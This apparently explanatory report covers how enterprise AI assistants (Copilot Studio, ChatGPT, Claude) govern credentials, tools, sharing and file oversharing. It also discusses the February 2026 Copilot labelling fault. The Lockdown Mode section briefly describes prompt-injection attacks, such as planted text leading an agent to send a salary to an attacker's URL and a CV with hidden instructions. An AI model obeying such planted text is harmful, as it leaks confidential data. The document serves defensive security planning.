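Administrators can remove the option to use maker credentials for a whole environment (a container for a group of agents and their data) or for a group of environments. Microsoft's release plan scheduled a preview of this control for 3 September 2025. General release slipped by almost a year, from 19 September 2025 to 30 October 2025 and then to 25 August 2026, according to copies of three Microsoft notices posted by itelio. All three notices describe the control as off by default, so a company still allows maker credentials unless an administrator turns the control on.

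Microsoft warns that turning the control on affects existing agents as well as new ones, and switches all their tools to end-user credentials at once. Users then have to sign in to each connected service, and people without an account there lose access. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is present to sign in. An administrator who wanted to fix Dana's agent could break a nightly sales report in the same environment, so it would be safer to move the report to a separate environment first. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made query for its security software that finds published agents using their author's credentials, which would show what the change is likely to affect.

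Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a newer control that stops makers from sharing agents and flows that depend on unsafe identities, such as maker credentials. Microsoft planned a preview for July 2026 and general release for September. Dana could still build and test an agent with her own access, but she could not share it with the intern. This seems to fit the problem better, since using Dana's credential does little harm while she is the only person using the agent.

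### Why agents in Slack and on schedules share a connection

ChatGPT offers a similar choice for the agents that employees build and share. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder chooses either an "end-user account" for each app, where everyone signs in separately, or an "agent-owned account", where everyone shares one connection.

An agent-owned connection can still use a person's account. If the builder connects a personal account, the agent is in effect using maker credentials, even though the connection is called "agent-owned". The agent has its own identity only if the builder connects a service account, which is an account created for software. OpenAI recommends a service account where possible and advises against a personal account unless the builder understands the risks, because other people may be able to see the builder's data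 and act as the builder. Administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with agent-owned connections.

In Slack, every app the agent uses must have a shared connection. OpenAI says this is because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. Other runs without a live user generally depend on shared connections for similar reasons. If Dana put the leave agent in a Slack channel using her own account, everyone in the channel could ask it questions with HR's access. OpenAI advises builders who do this to use a trusted, employee-only channel and restrict what the connection can do.

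By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before it changes anything through an app. The intern's question about salaries wouldn't trigger that request, because the agent only has to read a file to answer. A builder can also add constraints, such as letting the agent send email only to one domain or read only one Google document. These limit what the agent can request but don't filter what the app returns. OpenAI points out that an agent barred from searching email for "confidential" could still receive a message containing that word through a different search. So Dana would do better to restrict the agent to the leave policies than to ban searches for "salary".

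Scheduled work doesn't always need a shared connection. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted an app's access to continue after the user goes offline. Microsoft's delegated exchange supports this with refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens for background work. An agent that prepares a report for Dana every night could therefore keep using the authority Dana delegated, if the product supported it. If it needed approval for something unusual, it could send a request to Dana's phone and continue with other work while it waited. South and colleagues describe an existing standard for such requests, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication.

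This works less well when the job doesn't belong to one person. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee by ordering equipment from IT, creating an account in the HR system and enrolling the person in benefits. If the agent depends on the access of the manager who started it, the job may fail halfway when that manager changes roles or leaves. South argues that such an agent needs a lasting identity of its own.

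### When an agent should have its own account

An agent identity is useful even when everyone could sign in, because it can have less access than any of the people who use it. For Eli's sales work, the company could create an account that can read customer records and product information but not the HR folder. Eli could still paste the reorganisation plan into the conversation, but the agent could no longer come across it in a search.

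A dedicated account also solves Duffy's problem without exposing a person's access. An administrator could give the account read access to the ServiceNow records that colleagues are meant to see and review those permissions in one place. The agent would keep working if Duffy left.

The drawback is that the file store can no longer distinguish between users. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output, and warns that a finance chief's agent could otherwise reveal salaries in a chat channel. For a shared agent, this means giving the account access only to what its least privileged user may see. That doesn't work for some useful agents, such as one that tells employees their own salaries. Its account would need to read everyone's salary, and the file store could not stop it from telling Eli what Dana earns. End-user credentials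 are better for that job because the HR system can return only the signed-in person's record.

Attackers can target an always-available account at any time. If one takes it over, cancelling its current token ends the session but leaves the account and its permissions in place. South therefore wants companies to be able to delete a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, much as they remove an employee who leaves. Forgotten accounts also need to be removed. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a preview policy, off by default, that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

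An agent can also have its own identity without using it to reach the company's data. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that new agents automatically receive an Entra identity if the company has enabled the feature, and that Entra records the agent's owner as its sponsor. But only agents running in Microsoft Teams use that identity all the way to a connector. Elsewhere, connectors still use the older sign-in methods, and Entra doesn't apply Conditional Access rules for the agent identity to those calls. Dana's agent could therefore have its own entry in the company directory while its file search still ran on Dana's account.

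The permissions in that entry can also be incomplete. When a maker adds individual actions from a connector, Entra lists those actions, but when a maker adds the whole connector, Entra lists a single permission to use everything it offers. Entra lists nothing for custom connectors and Model Context Protocol servers, so an administrator who relies on the list might conclude that an agent can't access a database that it queries.

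Both Copilot Studio and ChatGPT let the builder choose credentials for individual tools or apps, so one agent can use different credentials for different tools. Dana's agent could use a service account to search the leave policies, which are the same for everyone, and the intern's own account to look up the intern's remaining leave. It could also use the service account to send Dana a weekly list of unanswered questions, with a constraint that allowed messages only to Dana.

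## How do today's enterprise assistants divide tools among employees?

Credentials determine which files an employee's agent can open, but the agent has a web search or email tool only if the assistant's settings allow it. Vendors organise these settings differently. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude mostly grant tools to people through roles, while Microsoft's Copilot Studio mostly restricts the agents people build, based on the environment they build them in.

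### Roles that add up

On ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, a workspace owner can create custom roles and assign them to groups or, in some workspaces, directly to people. For most features, a role can be set to On, which grants the feature, Default, which copies the setting for the whole workspace, or Off, which withholds it. According to OpenAI, someone with several roles gets a feature if any of them grants it, even if another is set to Off.

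Suppose everyone at the company has a role called All Staff, with web search On. To stop Dana's agent from searching the web, the administrator gives Dana a second role, called HR, with web search Off. The agent can still search, because All Staff grants it.

The Default setting can have the same effect less visibly. If All Staff has web search at Default and the workspace setting is On, All Staff grants Dana web search even though neither of Dana's roles has it set to On. To deny Dana web search with ordinary roles, the administrator has to make sure none of Dana's roles grants it, which may mean removing Dana from All Staff.

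A Lockdown Mode role works differently. It restricts certain features whatever the person's other roles grant. The combined rule is:

A = S ∧ (G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ) ∧ ¬L ∧ P

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A is true if the agent may use the tool on a particular item. S is true if the person's seat type and plan include the feature. Each G is true if that ordinary role grants the feature, either directly or through Default. L is true if a Lockdown Mode role restricts the feature. P is true if the source system lets the person's account reach the item. P counts as true for web search because the live web has no source-system permission to check.

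With 1 for true and 0 for false, Dana's two possible configurations come out like this:

| Dana's roles | Calculation for live web search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HR (Off) and All Staff (On) | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 1) ∧ ¬0 ∧ 1 | Allowed |
| The same, plus a Lockdown Mode role | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 1) ∧ ¬1 ∧ 1 | Denied |

Apps add more conditions, because the administrator must also have switched on the particular action.

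On the Enterprise plan, an owner can let group managers edit the roles assigned to their groups. An edit affects every group that has the role, so if sales and HR share one, a sales manager who turns on web search for Eli also turns it on for Dana in HR, perhaps without realizing it.

Claude's Enterprise plan combines roles in the same way, which Anthropic says is deliberate, so that a company can give everyone a basic role and add to it. In ChatGPT, a role can depart from the organisation-wide default, but in Claude, no role can grant a tool, such as web search, that an owner has turned off for the organisation. That organisation-wide setting can't give Dana and Eli different tools, because it applies to both.

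Anthropic advises companies to keep employees who need tighter restrictions out of the broad group. Its training course gives the example of a company called Pluto, whose payments engineers would get too many connectors if they belonged to the general engineering group. Pluto gives them a separate group with its own role. Dana's company could do the same for HR, but it would have to make sure that nobody later added HR to the broad group. This could easily happen if the company's directory put every new employee in an "all employees" group.

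Claude's custom roles also have no effect on anyone whose main role is built in, such as User, so putting Dana in a group with a restrictive role doesn't restrict her while she is still a User. Once an administrator changes her main role to Custom, she gets only the capabilities her groups' roles grant, as Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* explains. But if the company syncs roles from its directory, a sync can return her to a built-in role unless the directory maps one of her groups to Custom.

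Turning off "web search" may not cut off access to the web, because Claude in Chrome, which browses and acts on web pages, has its own switch. A role set to "All capabilities" gains new features as they launch, including ones still in testing, which is the opposite of fail-safe defaults.

Because a person's access can come from several roles, administrators need to see the combined result. Claude has a view that lists everything a person can use and which role granted it. ChatGPT has a similar test for model access, but for other features OpenAI tells administrators to review the person's seat, workspace defaults and roles.

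### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations on 13 February 2026, and on 4 June announced its extension to personal and self-serve Business accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

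OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving after a prompt injection has succeeded. Suppose an attacker plants text that gets Dana's agent to add Eli's salary to the address of a page on the attacker's site and then open it. The attacker would receive the salary as part of the request. When the mode is on, the agent can browse only cached copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

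OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes and what stays the same:

| Capability | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not display them in ordinary responses or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for text and code | Users can't approve network access for the code it generates |
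| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
| File uploads, image generation and memory | No change |
| Sharing conversations | No change |
| Use of conversations to improve models | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

Dana could therefore still share a conversation that quotes the reorganisation plan, unless the administrator separately restricted sharing. If Dana also has Codex, the company needs to check Codex's network settings, which can limit the agent to a list of approved domains.

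Apps need the most attention. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In a managed workspace, such as one on the Enterprise plan, it doesn't automatically disable every app. The administrator chooses which apps and actions people in Lockdown Mode can use, and OpenAI sorts the options by risk:

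- **High risk, not recommended:** any read or write action in an app the company doesn't trust, and write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- **Medium risk, use with caution:** read actions in a trusted app, write actions whose results only trusted people can see, and searches of an index that administrators manage.

There is no low-risk category. Reading from a trusted app doesn't change anything an attacker could see, but it can put sensitive data in the model's context, which another action could then send out. For Dana, reading the plan in SharePoint is medium risk, and so is posting to a channel that only HR can see. Sending email to any address is high risk. Some write actions are harder to judge. For instance, creating a calendar event can send confidential text outside the company if the invitation goes to an external guest.

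OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Data might still leave through an app the administrator has allowed, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique. The launch announcement called the restrictions "deterministic", which is consistent with this because a disabled tool stays disabled whatever the model reads, while other tools remain available. The mode also doesn't stop prompt injection from distorting an answer. If Dana uploaded a CV with hidden instructions, the agent might still recommend the wrong candidate.

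It matters whether Dana can turn Lockdown Mode off herself, and OpenAI's documentation is unclear. Its instructions for switching the mode off for one chat cover only personal and self-serve Business accounts. In a managed workspace, an owner has to remove someone from the Lockdown Mode role to restore what the role restricts, which suggests that Dana can't turn it off herself. But OpenAI's FAQ says that users can turn it off for one chat, without saying which accounts this applies to. The administrator can find out by giving the role to a test account and checking whether the switch appears.

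### Limits on what a connector can do

An agent that can read an employee's mailbox may not need to send from it. In ChatGPT, administrators can switch an app's read and write actions on or off, although OpenAI notes that some apps don't offer this choice. When an app gains new actions, the administrator can have ChatGPT enable all of them, only the read actions, or none. Choosing none doesn't affect actions that are already on. New apps are generally off by default on the Enterprise and Edu plans, but apps are on by default on Business.

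Administrators also choose when ChatGPT needs approval to act. They can require approval for every action, only for changes, or only for actions that ChatGPT classifies as higher risk. For some apps, they can also choose never to require it. These settings apply to ordinary conversations but not to the workspace agents that employees build and share. An agent's builder chooses which actions it can take and which need approval. Dana might therefore have to approve a change in a chat but not when using a colleague's agent to make the same change.

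If Eli connected a personal email account to the company's ChatGPT, the agent could move company data into a mailbox the company doesn't control. For apps that support it, administrators can list the email domains whose accounts employees may connect. An empty list allows every domain.

Conversely, Dana might connect her work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, where her work roles don't apply. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block this for supported apps. The block covers only new connections, so any Dana had already made would keep working.

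Claude has three levels for each connector or individual tool. "Blocked" hides it from the model, "Needs approval" makes the employee confirm each call, and "Always allow" lets the employee skip the confirmation. With those levels ranked from lowest to highest, the most an employee can have is:

E = min(O, max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ))

O is the organisation's policy for the tool, and each R is the level in one of the employee's roles. Suppose the organisation's policy for sending email is "Always allow", and Dana has two roles, All Staff with "Needs approval" and HR with "Blocked". Dana gets "Needs approval", the higher of the two levels, so her agent can send email if she confirms it. If the organisation changed its policy to "Blocked", neither Dana's agent nor Eli's could send email. Employees can choose a stricter setting for themselves, but not a looser one.

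Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, has an extra check. Unless an administrator changes a separate setting, employees must approve, for each task, any tools that can write, even if every other setting is "Always allow".

Anthropic enforces these levels on its own servers, so a call to a blocked tool fails even if the employee's mobile app still shows the tool as available. If the permissions don't load, the system denies access. But the levels don't cover connectors that employees run on their own computers. If Eli installed one, the company would have to control it another way, such as by managing what Eli's computer can run.

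### Rules for the place where an agent is built

Copilot Studio administrators can write data policies that restrict which connectors agents may use in particular environments. A policy can cover every environment, selected environments, or all but a few. Connectors fall into three groups: Business, Non-business and Blocked. An agent can't use a Blocked connector or combine a Business connector with a Non-business one.

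This lets an administrator forbid a combination of tools that would each be acceptable alone. In an environment for HR, the administrator could put SharePoint in Business and HTTP, which sends requests to web addresses, in Non-business. Someone in HR could then build an agent that reads the reorganisation plan or one that calls an outside website, but not one that does both. This restriction is a cruder version of the ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose, because it depends on which connectors an agent has, not on what the agent has read.

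The groups work less well for a connector with both safe and unsafe uses. An HR agent may need Outlook to write to employees, so the administrator would put Outlook in the Business group with SharePoint. The agent could then read the plan and email it to someone outside the company. For email, Microsoft also recommends disabling particular actions and having a person approve high-risk ones.

Data policies can also control features that aren't ordinary connectors. An administrator can stop makers from using public websites as a knowledge source, publishing an agent to WhatsApp, or having an agent start work in response to an outside event. For HTTP requests and some knowledge sources, the administrator can list permitted addresses instead of blocking them entirely.

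If an agent breaks a policy, its maker sees an error and can't publish the agent. Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer grants exemptions. Microsoft's *Data policies* says a policy change usually takes less than an hour to reach every existing agent, but can take up to 24 hours in the most extreme cases.

New connectors go into a default group, so one that nobody reviews may remain available. Microsoft developed advanced connector policies partly to fix this. They block all certified connectors, meaning those Microsoft has tested, until an administrator allows them, and they can also restrict individual actions and Model Context Protocol servers. Microsoft announced their general release in June 2026, but according to a later update in itelio's copy of the notice, the feature "has been disabled" and a new date will follow. A company should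 check that it can use the feature before relying on it. Even with the feature, custom connectors still need the older data policies.

Companies can also use environments to separate experiments from finished agents. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators could automatically send makers to personal development environments, where rules limit which connectors they can use and how widely they can share. A separate process then checks finished agents and moves them into production. Microsoft suggests confining risky tools, such as direct HTTP requests, to development. This keeps those tools away from most employees, but a test agent connected to the real HR folder could still leak the plan.

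The weakness of environment rules for this company is that they depend on where someone built the agent, not on who is using it. If Dana uses an agent from the sales environment, it has the tools that sales allows and, with end-user credentials, can read whatever Dana can read. The HR environment's policy doesn't apply to that agent, so the company also has to control who can use it.

### Limits on sharing agents

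In Copilot Studio, editors can change, share and publish an agent, while viewers can only chat with it. Administrators can stop makers, the people who build agents, from adding either kind of user. They can also cap the number of individual viewers and prevent makers from sharing an agent with security groups. An example in Microsoft's documentation sets the viewer cap at 20.

A cap on viewers limits the damage from a badly built agent, but the administrator still doesn't know whether the right people have access. Twenty viewers might all work in sales, or they might include someone from outside sales, such as Dana. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, administrators can choose which users and groups may interact with agents. They can also block a single agent across the organisation.

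Microsoft enforces sharing limits when someone tries to share an agent, so people who already have access keep it. If an agent has too many viewers when the rule takes effect, its owner can remove people but can't add any until the number of viewers is within the limit. The limits apply only to agents that require users to sign in, so a maker can avoid them by turning sign-in off, unless the administrator has used a data policy to prohibit agents without sign-in.

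Anthropic's sharing controls have a similar gap. Claude administrators can decide which roles may share projects, and with whom, but turning off project sharing does not remove existing shares. In both products, an administrator who tightens the rules also has to look for old shares.

Some kinds of sharing carry less risk because they leave out the sharer's access. In ChatGPT, an employee can share a link that lets a colleague set up the same scheduled task. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* says the link includes the instructions and schedule but not the creator's chat history, earlier results or app credentials. If Dana shares a task that summarises new HR documents each week, Eli gets the instructions without Dana's access to the documents. The instructions could still reveal confidential information if Dana had named the people facing redundancy in them.

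### Person, agent, connector, environment or label

Most companies will need several of these controls, because each one misses something the others can catch.

| What the rule attaches to | ChatGPT | Claude Enterprise | Microsoft's agent products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Seat type, custom roles and Lockdown Mode roles | Custom roles, assigned through groups | Which users and groups may use agents |
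| Agent | Actions and approvals chosen by the agent's builder | Separate switches for products such as Cowork and Claude in Chrome | Sharing limits, and blocks on single agents |
| Connector | App access, with read and write switches for many apps | Three levels for each tool | Data groups and lists of permitted addresses |
| Workspace or environment | Defaults that roles can change | A ceiling that roles can't exceed | Data policies, and limits on maker credentials |
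| Data label | Exclusions for some Microsoft apps | None in custom roles | Labels shown in agents' answers |

Rules about people work for giving Eli web access and denying it to Dana, and they are fairly easy to explain to the employees affected. But these rules don't protect a file that both Eli and Dana can read, because Dana's Lockdown Mode role doesn't affect Eli's agent.

Environment rules can prevent a single agent from combining confidential files with an outside connection, no matter who uses the agent. They work better for an agent that a department builds once for many people to share than for a general assistant like Eli's, which needs tools for both confidential files and outside connections for ordinary work.

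A rule attached to the data could protect the plan from Eli's agent as well as Dana's. In ChatGPT, an administrator can block the SharePoint app from reaching a particular site or files with a chosen sensitivity label. But the block applies to the whole workspace, so Dana's agent would also lose access to the plan, which Dana needs for work.

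## Why do assistants that respect file permissions still expose confidential files?

An assistant that uses an employee's credential can open only what that employee can open. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows people only company data that they have at least permission to view. But employees often have permission to view far more than anyone meant to show them, a problem administrators call oversharing.

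Suppose Dana draws up a seating plan for an office move and saves it on the project's site, which everyone in the company can open. It has no desks for people whose jobs the reorganisation will cut. One of Eli's colleagues in sales, who can't open the reorganisation plan, asks her agent where she will sit after the move. The agent searches the company's files, finds the seating plan and tells her that her name isn't on it.

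The access controls worked. The file store checked whether the colleague had permission, and she did. Taking web and email tools away from everyone in sales would not have prevented the exposure, because the agent needed neither. Dana made the mistake, and it would probably have gone unnoticed before the company had agents.

### Why the mistake used to stay hidden

Companies have long relied, mostly without deciding to, on the effort of searching to keep badly protected files private. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, permissions at its customers were "an unmanaged jungle" and security came from obscurity. If a company had 2,000 sites open to all staff, and each took five minutes to look through, an employee hunting for salaries would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and few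 people would spend that long.

Ordinary search engines had already removed some of this effort. Anyone who typed "redundancies" into the company's search box could have found an open file on the subject. But they would have had to suspect that redundancies were coming, choose a word that appeared in the file, and read through the results. Eli's colleague asked only about desks, and the agent found a file she didn't know existed. Microsoft similarly warns that Copilot draws on everything a user can open, including widely shared files "that the user is unaware of".

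*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a Fortune report from 3 December, describes a sketch by Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm. The sketch makes the same point with an invented employee and file. The employee, Brenda, asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February.

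John also quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, who says he has seen "many cases where agents have revealed material information to employees" who shouldn't have had access to it. Bargury gives no number, names no company and doesn't describe what the employees learned. Zenity sells software for policing companies' agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this. His claim is still plausible, because this can happen when a file has been shared too widely and an employee asks an ordinary question.

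### How files end up open

Most oversharing inside a company comes from settings rather than malice, according to Minasyan's post for Microsoft, *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (2025).

The simplest cause is a site that the whole company can open. Someone creates it for a project that everyone needs to follow, and later someone else adds a file that only a few people should read. Microsoft has noticed that people don't always check who can open a folder before they upload to it. Dana correctly thought of the site as the place for documents about the move.

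Sharing links are another cause. A link can work for named people, for everyone in the organisation or for anyone who has it. If the default is one of the two broader kinds, an employee in a hurry will send that kind, and the recipient can forward it.

A file normally takes its permissions from its folder, and the folder takes them from the site. When someone gives a folder its own permissions, that folder stops inheriting the site's. If an administrator later restricts the site, the folder can stay as open as it was, and anyone who checks only the site's settings will think the folder is restricted too.

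Files can also be exposed through groups that nobody reviews. Microsoft finds that some employees prefer sharing with a large group to sharing with individuals, but the group's membership changes after the file is shared. The broadest group, "Everyone except external users", covers all of the company's own staff. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, adds that access granted for a project may outlast the project, while the people responsible for the files move to other jobs.

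### How many companies checked first

The most widely reported figure on permissions reviews before AI deployment comes from Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. According to Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), the research firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American or British organisations with at least 500 employees between May and July 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76 per cent of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data, and that 43 per cent of respondents "had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risk" before doing so.

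The article's summary line describes the 43 per cent as a share of organisations with AI agents, but its text refers to respondents and AI tools. Syskit's summary suggests that the figure covers only organisations that had adopted the tools, which would make it about 107 out of roughly 250. Some of the other 57 per cent had done a partial review. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their reviews were "thorough".

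A second survey, by the software firm ShareGate, covered reviews done after organisations turned on Microsoft's AI tools, which Syskit's question excluded. Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, which carries ShareGate's press release, reports that 51 per cent had completed an organisation-wide governance review since turning the tools on. Both companies sell governance software and so had an interest in finding problems, but both surveys found that around half of organisations hadn't done a full review.

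Other answers in Syskit's survey help to explain why. While 83 per cent of respondents were confident that they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4 per cent could have given an outside auditor a complete access report within an hour. 91 per cent were confident that AI would show people only content they were authorised to see, but 58 per cent admitted that the wrong departments could already open confidential content. If the last two figures cover the whole sample, at least 49 per cent of respondents gave both answers.

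These answers are consistent, because an assistant can follow every permission and still show sales an HR file if the file store's settings allow sales to open it. The confidence is justified only if "authorised" means what the system allows, and an executive who hears the word will probably think it means what the company intended.

*Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of those ShareGate surveyed had already had an AI tool surface sensitive internal data that it shouldn't have had access to, including HR records. The figure relies on IT staff knowing about such events, though, and an employee who learns a colleague's salary from an agent has little reason to report it.

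### What Microsoft recommends

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations deploying Copilot. It recommends "just enough access", which is least privilege applied to employees. Its example of a mistake is an "HR Benefits" site that every employee can see when only the HR team should. Setting these permissions takes judgement, since employees have good reasons to read about their benefits.

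Microsoft's detailed guidance begins with preventing new mistakes. An administrator changes the default sharing link from one that works for the whole organisation to one that works for specific people, and removes "Everyone except external users" from the recipients employees can choose.

The next step is to make sure every site has an owner, because someone has to decide who should have access. Microsoft's tools can flag sites with fewer than two owners. In Syskit's survey, 47 per cent of respondents named sites, teams and groups without owners as a key concern. Owners then say whether unused sites are still needed. If a site isn't, the administrator makes it read-only and later archives it. Copilot can't access the site once it is archived.

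Administrators can look for overshared files on the remaining sites by running a report that counts the people with access to each site, and others that track recent use of the broadest kinds of sharing. Microsoft also offers a weekly risk assessment, but by default it covers only the 100 most active sites. A project site unused since 2022 won't be among them, so the administrator has to set up a separate assessment or rely on the report that covers every site.

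These reports count the people who have access but don't show whether they should have it. Microsoft therefore has administrators ask the owners of doubtful sites to check the groups and individual files and correct the permissions. Even this might not protect Dana's seating plan. The site for the office move is supposed to be open to everyone, so a reviewer could reasonably approve it. If the owner is the facilities manager, a seating plan will seem to belong there. Software that scans for sensitive information and labels it might also miss the plan, because it contains only names and desks.

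Reviews take time, so Microsoft offers several ways to limit the exposure in the meantime. They differ mainly in whether they stop people from opening the file or only stop an assistant from using it.

| Measure | Who can still open the file | What happens in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the permissions | The people who need it | Copilot can use it only for those people |
| Restricted Access Control | A group that the administrator names | Copilot can use it only for that group |
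| Restricted Content Discovery | Everyone who could before | Copilot and company-wide search leave it out |
| A policy tied to a sensitivity label | Everyone who could before | Copilot can't use the contents |
| Archiving the site | Nobody, apart from administrators' searches | Copilot can't use it |

In *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents*, Heil (2026) reports a small test in which an agent built in Copilot Studio found and summarised a file on a site hidden with Restricted Content Discovery. The person using the agent had permission to open the file, so the agent didn't bypass any access control. Minasyan, by contrast, describes the setting as blocking a site from both Copilot and agents. Restricted Content Discovery is quick to apply, but it doesn't remove anyone's access, so a company that needs to keep people out of a site should use Restricted Access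 Control while it corrects the permissions.

A company can give some employees an assistant before it finishes all this. Microsoft's plan includes an optional pilot, in which a small group uses Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. The company then extends Copilot to more people while it fixes the oversharing, and keeps monitoring afterwards. Many organisations have preferred to wait, which avoids the new exposure but leaves every file open to the same people as before. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey by CoreView, another company that sells Microsoft 365 security, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data.

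### The February 2026 labelling fault

In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a different kind of failure, in which Copilot ignored a restriction that administrators had set correctly.

Employees can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to an email or document. An administrator can then write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label, even for someone who has permission to open it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the policy working as intended in a test, in which the author sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Even when the policy works, it can reveal that a confidential email exists.

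On 21 January, customers began to report that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite the policy. In a notice on 3 February, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders don't appear to have been affected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and the Project Bunny test took place after the fix arrived.

The emails were in the users' own folders. Copilot could have given Dana a summary of a confidential email that Dana had sent or was still writing, but the fault did not let Eli's Copilot search Dana's mailbox. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in a thread, some of them written by other people. But the user would already have had those emails. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug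 Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reproduces a statement in which Microsoft said its access controls had remained intact.

In this case, a rule about what the assistant could process failed. Nobody's permissions were too wide, so this wasn't oversharing. It also wasn't an example of one employee seeing another's data, although some headlines could leave that impression.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's defence "technically true" but beside the point, because the companies had forbidden the AI to process the emails, whoever was asking. The objection is fair, since a company may have such a rule because a regulation keeps certain personal data out of AI systems, regardless of the user's own access. Processing the emails also creates a risk of leaks. If Dana had pasted an AI summary of her week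 into a channel with forty members, it could have included a confidential email that the policy should have kept out. No such leak has come to light, but Microsoft's public notices don't give the number of emails or organisations affected.

The fault was also easy to miss. Microsoft listed the author's organisation as affected, but the author learned of the problem from a reader's comment. A company that relies on labels should test them regularly by labelling a harmless email in each folder and asking the assistant about it.

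### Is this just an old permissions problem?

Many people who work on this problem say that AI didn't cause it. Cosgrove's (2026) opinion piece is titled *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. Simon Azzopardi, who runs CoreView, told Palmer that the risk "was always there" and that AI had made it visible and urgent. ShareGate's Benjamin Niaulin says that AI and Copilot exposed the governance problem but didn't create it.

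Much of this is right. If the company switched off every agent tomorrow, all staff could still open Dana's seating plan, and so could a criminal who stole any employee's password. The lasting remedy is still to correct the permissions, as it was before agents. Companies also leak a lot of information without AI. In ShareGate's survey, 38 per cent of the organisations that had suffered a governance incident had left former employees or guests with access they should have lost.

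The people making this argument mostly sell tools for managing permissions, and Bargury, who emphasises what agents do differently, sells tools for monitoring agents. Each diagnosis is a reason to buy the speaker's product, though that doesn't make either diagnosis wrong.

But risk depends on how likely something is, as well as whether it is possible. An open file that two people might find in ten years becomes a bigger problem when, with the same permissions, it can appear in an answer to any of a thousand employees this week. Toni Frankola, Syskit's chief executive, also argues that assistants make such files easier to find, even though Syskit sells permission tools. Companies may therefore need to deal with open files before they deploy agents, even if those files could otherwise have waited.

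Besides speeding up searches, assistants can leave confidentiality warnings out of their summaries. Someone who opens a file called "Don't Share" learns that they shouldn't be reading it and may close it, but someone who reads only a summary may repeat the contents in a meeting without knowing that they were confidential. Minasyan also notes that Copilot and agents can combine information from different contexts, which is the aggregation problem that Surapani and colleagues describe. A permission review may not catch this problem, because each file can be properly open on its own.

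Treating this as an old permissions problem is therefore a good start, but it isn't enough. A thorough clean-up would remove access to the seating plan from people who were never meant to see it. But Eli would still have access to the reorganisation plan, because HR shared that folder with Eli on purpose, and Eli's agent could still email the plan to anyone.

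## How can one employee's agent leak data that a colleague's agent is restricted to protect?

Dana is a restricted user because her agent has no outside email or live web access. Eli is a less-restricted user whose agent has both. An attacker who wants the reorganisation plan can therefore target Eli's agent instead of Dana's.

### Counting the ways out

An outbound channel is any tool or side effect through which data can leave the company. For a file d, let R(d) be the set of people whose agents can read it, and let C(p) be the set of outbound channels that person p's agent has. The channels through which d can leave are the union of those sets:

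Out(d) = ⋃ C(p), over every person p in R(d)

A channel drops out of Out(d) only when no agent that can read d still has that channel. If Dana and Eli were the plan's only readers, Out(plan) would be ∅ ∪ {email, web} = {email, web}, the same as if the administrator had never restricted Dana's agent.

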